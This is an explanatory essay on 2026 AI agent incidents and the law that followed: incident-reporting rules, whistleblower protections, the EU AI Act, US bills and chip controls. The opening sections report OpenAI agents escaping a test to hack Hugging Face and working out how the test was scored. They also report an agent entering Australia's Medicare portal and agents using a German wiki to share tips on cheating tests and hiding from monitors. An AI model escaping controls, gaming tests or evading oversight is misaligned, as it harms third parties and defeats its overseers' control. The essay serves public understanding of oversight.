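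The agents first tried to escape around 9 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. The public first heard about it on 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew then that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were.

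Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reports that OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only after reading Hugging Face's post. Staff found the evidence in the company's logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day in a statement that said its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the team started looking after the post appeared. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't say what they were.

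Hugging Face, the victim, also published more detail than OpenAI at first. It released a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in one of them that the agents had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services.

OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. On 26 August METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were trying to get the solutions.

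But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the investigators had only a few days on site and looked at roughly the week of the breach. They didn't examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage was gone. After the November elections, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin complained that the public still hadn't heard the full story of how a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

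### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files, and nobody in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it started after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tips mailbox of the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

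Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach by then, though it isn't clear that Altman did.

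| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim found out | Within days, by itself | From OpenAI's email, which staff saw on 11 September |
| OpenAI found out | 18–19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the victim | Around 20 July | 10 September |
| Public found out | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |

The longest delay in the Medicare case was the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the four weeks after that, but not the initial delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The Australian government then added its own delay, which Australians can trace because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and texts.

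### The wiki OpenAI didn't mention

Another incident became public only because outsiders found it. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Researchers at Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that employees had discovered it and intervened.

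OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer the claim about executives. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer their questions.

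Nolan reports OpenAI's defence that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for which incidents to make public. The defence has some merit, because models misbehave often during testing and a company that published every case might make the serious ones harder to notice. But the wiki belonged to someone else. Its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a way round the deletions. An explanation from OpenAI would have helped the moderators. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to avoid more bad news.

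### Would the law have required a report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Counsel Stack publishes the text of the law.

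New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips written before the final amendments, says the period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days to do so, or two for the most severe incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a more detailed timetable that allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

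The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach if each rule had covered it. The deadlines run from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Time limit | Deadline for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |

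OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines, but in the Hugging Face case it went public two or three days after finding the evidence, which would have met them all.

However, the American laws may not cover either case. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the four kinds of event that count as a critical safety incident in California:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
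- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such deception.

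The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit any of them, since nobody was hurt, the agent didn't take any model's weights, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach might fit the last one, because OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the agents escaped its controls. But a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. The wiki is a better candidate, because the agents there exchanged advice on hiding from monitors, though a regulator would still have to show that the catastrophic risk had risen.

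Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. He is probably right about the Medicare event, but whether the laws cover the other two is at least open to dispute. New York's law would leave much the same gap, since its definition lists events similar to those in the other laws, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

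The European rules seem to have led OpenAI to send a report about the wiki. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received the report, but wouldn't say when it arrived. It is unclear whether those rules would cover a minor breach of an Australian website.

Even a timely report might not have helped the victims. In California, these reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary once a year. It may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report could describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to tell even the organisation the agents attacked.

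In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. It intends to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It hasn't said how long companies will have to report. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they support mandatory reporting, according to the Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

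### Who can blow the whistle

Incident reports usually come after something has gone wrong. Suppose a tester warns managers that a virology model is dangerous and they release it anyway. SB 53 makes large developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to report the specific danger until it has caused harm. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the law therefore leaves it to employees to give early warning.

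Whether an employee can give that warning safely depends on their job:

| Person | What SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect |
|---|---|
| Tester who assesses catastrophic risk | Reporting the danger, even if the company broke no law, or reporting a violation |
| Engineer with no safety duties | Reporting a violation, such as a false statement about the model's risks, but probably not the danger alone |
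| Contractor hired to attack the model | Nothing, unless a court decides the contractor is really an employee |
| Outside evaluation company | Nothing |

The last two rows matter because developers often use contractors and outside evaluators for this kind of testing. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors and protects reports of significant danger to even one person. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects family members. Similar protection would help in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

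The tester needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial, but doesn't have to be right. The danger must also meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and nobody can calculate in advance how many people a new virus would kill. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward. It also points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs the model to carry out, no matter how large.

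The tester can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief the board every quarter. The board briefings could make it harder for a manager to ignore the tester, because the directors would also know about the concern.

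If the company punishes the tester, the tester can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once the tester shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, so the threat of a lawsuit matters much more than the fine.

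### What a contract can still prevent

AI companies usually make employees sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. SB 53 bans contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a protected report, such as one to the attorney general.

But the law's list of people to tell doesn't include journalists or the public. If the tester gave the results to a newspaper, or warned a hospital directly, the company might be able to sue for breach of contract. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki took this kind of risk, which may be why they didn't give their names. An agreement could also stop an employee from publicly discussing a danger that falls below the legal threshold.

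Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. The tester's evidence might include a working procedure for growing the virus, and publishing it could cause the harm the tester wanted to prevent. A confidential report to a regulator avoids that risk, but it only helps if the regulator acts on it. LawAI doubts that California is ready to act on such reports. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company broke no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing.

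### Proposals in Congress

When the wiki story broke in September, no federal law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents promptly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill to cover more kinds of incident and might go ahead without Obernolte.

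Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of substantial dangers that aren't illegal, and stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. It would therefore fill several of the gaps in California's law.

Wiblin sees some signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress could win enough votes in both parties to override a presidential veto, but he calls this less certain than support for tighter controls on chip exports. Congress can investigate more quickly than it can legislate. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and their committees can make executives testify under oath. Ryan and Casar could then repeat the questions that OpenAI refused to answer.

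### From the right to warn to a resignation

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for better protection for employees who speak out. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

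The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 later required an anonymous internal channel and protected some reports of lawful but dangerous activity, though it did not include the right to go public.

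Some employees were asking for much more than permission to speak. The senior staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement about competitive pressure, wanted the government's help with a slowdown, which their companies' internal complaints procedures could not provide.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote in a social media post that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that the post got 153 million views in its first 36 hours. Within hours, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

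The resignation reached a huge audience and led other insiders to speak, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. Wiblin thinks that Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face breach did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. That is one commentator's judgement, and the two events came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Some of the best-known bills also came before the resignation, so it could not have influenced them. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September.

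Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development a few days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons for it. More than 100 Democrats urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess so that members could work on AI safeguards, but he sent them home to campaign for the midterms.

### Can insiders be wrong?

Insiders can be mistaken. Working at an AI company gives a researcher good evidence about what its models do, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030. Claims about what models have done are also much easier to check. Anyone could look at the edits on the German wiki, and investigators could compare OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's. Coxon told CNN that the danger could rise dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research. No leaked document could settle that, so his forecast deserves attention,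 but less confidence than a report of a specific incident.

Employees who speak out may also have something to gain. Someone who still owns shares might exaggerate how powerful the company's models are, and someone who leaves might want attention or a new career as a campaigner. The first motive seems unlikely in Coxon's case, since NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up money suggests that a person is sincere, but they could still be wrong. Employees can also profit from staying silent, especially before a sale of shares, so the motives of colleagues who say that everything is fine should be questioned too.

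The objection that they are unrepresentative is stronger. People who resign in public are likely to be among the most worried, and contented colleagues rarely write posts that go viral. Coxon also claimed to describe what "the people building AI" believe, which one person's experience can't establish. Hubinger and Marks supported him, but they both work on safety at the same company. But contracts, shares and fear of dismissal keep some worried employees quiet, so the number who speak up could also understate the concern. An anonymous survey of all staff at the frontier developers would be better evidence of how common the concern is.

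When an employee reports a specific danger, it matters less whether their view is typical. If one tester out of a thousand says that a model can help someone grow a deadly virus, somebody has to repeat the test, even if the other 999 disagree. SB 53 protects the tester who reports the danger, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone at the attorney general's office will know how to check the claim.

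## What governments can require by law

How a regulator can respond to a tester's warning depends on the jurisdiction. In California, the attorney general could seek a fine if a developer lied about its model's dangers, but couldn't stop the release. EU officials could do both, at least within the European market.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Each tool in the table generally forces more on a developer than the one above it.

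| Tool | What it would mean for the virology model | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its assessment of the danger | California's SB 53 |
| Required risk management | The developer has to reduce the danger as well as describe it | EU AI Act |
| Inspection | Officials test the model themselves | EU AI Act |
| Fines | The developer pays if it neglected its duties | EU AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
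| Power to halt | Officials block the release or order a withdrawal | EU AI Act, within the European market |
| Control of chips | The developer can't get the computers to train the model | American export controls on China |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build or sell such a model | EU ban on "nudification" apps |

Weaker tools, such as inspections, often supply the evidence for stronger ones, such as fines. Officials can't fairly fine a company for ignoring a danger unless a document or an inspection shows that it knew, or should have known, about the danger. Chip controls don't require this evidence, because a government can restrict chips without knowing anything about the model a company would train on them. The controls can therefore work before a model is trained, but they block harmless models along with dangerous ones.

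Bans work best when lawmakers can say exactly what they are forbidding. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Most people would recognise such an app, but a ban on superintelligence is harder to write because it has to describe something that nobody has built.

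### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model trained with less computing.

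Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
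- assess and reduce the risks
- record serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these extra duties. This matters for the virology model, since nobody could recall the copies.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so officials need to know when a company released a model to judge whether it has broken the rules.

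### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or which safeguards are adequate, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

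Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and checks each model for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is below that level. By the time it releases the model, it sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

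This turns much of what the companies had promised voluntarily into a way of meeting a legal duty. But each developer still proposes its own limits. If a developer set a lenient limit on help with viruses, the AI Office would have to argue that the limit itself was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the company had skipped a test.

### What campaigners won and lost in the Code

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code, including developers, academics and civil society groups. They commented on three drafts, and independent chairs, among them Yoshua Bengio, decided what to keep. Campaigners for AI safety got much of what they wanted in the final text, which lists loss of control among the dangers developers must check and generally requires them to bring in external evaluators for their riskiest models.

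Groups concerned with civil rights got less of what they wanted from the Code. It asks developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, but these aren't among the four dangers that every signatory must assess in full. Reporters Without Borders left the process in 2025 because it thought the drafts did too little to protect reliable information. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the largest developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text.

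Participants could only send comments, which is a much weaker form of participation than having a vote or a veto. It is also hard to show which comments changed the text, because Bengio and several other chairs were already worried about catastrophic risk.

Civil society now has a formal role in advising on enforcement of the EU AI Act. On 16 November, the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, including Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who represents non-commercial views. Uuk (2026) also reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Forum can question and advise the AI Office but can't make it open a case.

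### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission's powers form a sequence, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* partly describes:

1. The AI Office asks a developer for documents. It must give a reason and a deadline, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is false or misleading.
2. If the answer isn't good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
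3. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's powers to inspect AI models, restrict access to them and issue fines took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, enough to matter to its shareholders.

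The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

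On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture, and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations could follow. The Commission had not announced any fines by early December.

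Virkkunen has also suggested that some warnings about extinction may be marketing. But according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she argued that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it shouldn't put it on the market. That rule is sensible for products, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Arab 48 reports her view that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, so the Commission can ask how a developer tested a model it sells in Europe. The Commission would have much less power over a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use in California.

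### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

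A developer with weak rules could comply with this part of SB 53 by following them, as it could with the Illinois audit law, though bad publicity might deter it from relying on weak rules.

The RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, and its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

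### China

China's government can block a public AI service before its launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect the provider, ask where the training data came from and suspend the service.

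The *Interim Measures* are mainly meant to control what people read and see. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state, and they also include more familiar rules on discrimination and privacy. They don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the virology model would be outside these rules during training and testing, when the developer could most easily contain the danger.

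Chinese officials have paid more attention to catastrophic risk since then. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), published under the guidance of China's internet regulator, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But it is guidance, without the thresholds or penalties of a law. China's government has more power than California's to stop a public chatbot, though its published rules are less detailed about what a frontier developer must do inside the laboratory.

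### The American president and binding rules

No American federal law requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". In March his administration asked Congress for an AI law, but none of the priorities AP lists, which are child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, would limit what a frontier developer can build.

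The administration has also opposed rules proposed by its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

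### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which covers much more than incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also write and follow a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, which are absent from SB 53. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

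The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model. If the verification organisation decided that the virology model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary, who could halt the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A longer order, lasting up to 90 days, would need a written finding, and extending it would need a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

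| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations for systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, measured over three years |
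| Largest ordinary fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, in the European market | No | No | Yes, including internal use |

A developer that ignored an emergency order could pay $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. The order could cover internal use, including the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach.

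The secretary of commerce works for the president, so an administration opposed to binding rules might never use this power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so no other agency could act on those grounds. The bill's test of acceptable risk is looser than the one Miotti and Wasil propose. A developer would have to reduce the danger only until the model's expected benefits outweighed it, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that to justify a large risk.

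Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced.

### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

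The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that disobeyed an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted to pass the bill before the end of the year.

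Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems offered to other people and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and escaped from a test. The bill also depends on a shutdown working, which it may not if the system has copied itself elsewhere.

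The most far-reaching proposal is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced in early September and published on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, which would put the burden of proof on them.

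Sanders and Casar deal with the problem of defining superintelligence by also banning "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. The bill also defines superintelligence partly by abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Regulators could test a model for abilities like these without judging whether it was smarter than people. But some current models deceive people in tests or speed up research, so a strict reading might ban systems that companies sell today. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured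 approach".

### Who should make the rules, Washington or the states?

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The technology industry has sought it for years, and so far Congress has refused. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding.

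Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that small businesses suffer most from conflicting rules. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The small-business argument is also weak for frontier laws, which mostly apply to a few very rich companies.

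Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says a president can't abolish state laws by order. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it and before a judge had decided the case. EPIC says the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

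The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. Under her new outline, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law with different requirements is more protective than the federal one.

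The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on other subjects. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, at a debate on 1 December, opposed broad preemption but said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A pandemic is one such risk. The dispute is mostly about what happens if the national law is weak. If that law sets only a minimum standard, states can add stronger rules, but under full preemption everyone has to wait for Congress to fix it.

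### Sixty votes, or sixty-seven

A bill normally needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a final vote by prolonging debate. Democrats will have 56 seats from January, so they would need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks they could probably get these for an AI bill.

If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that winning those Republican votes would be very difficult without weakening the rules so much that they do little good.

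US lawmakers can attach a measure to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. This works best for proposals that are already popular in both parties, which in late 2026 were restrictions on selling chips to China.

### Chips as a lever

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make them, and those that do depend on equipment from a small group of suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. A government can count and track chips much more easily than it can judge what a model might do.

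Three chip bills were close to becoming law in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put them in the defence bill:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues had described a version with a permanent ban.
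- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track exported chips.
- **The Match Act** would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

The defence bill itself still had to pass, as it has every year for half a century.

The bills respond to gaps in US controls on chip exports. By May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to data centres that supply Chinese companies.

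These controls could slow Chinese developers, but they don't require American developers to test their models or protect the weights. A bigger lead over China would weaken one common argument for racing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still use the extra time to race each other. The controls would also do little if Chinese spies could steal the finished models, which Wiblin considers entirely possible. He would like Congress to make companies fix their security before they train more powerful systems.

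If a government knew where all the large groups of chips in its country were, it could enforce a limit on training runs like the one Miotti and Wasil propose, without having to understand each model.

### Is the law too slow?

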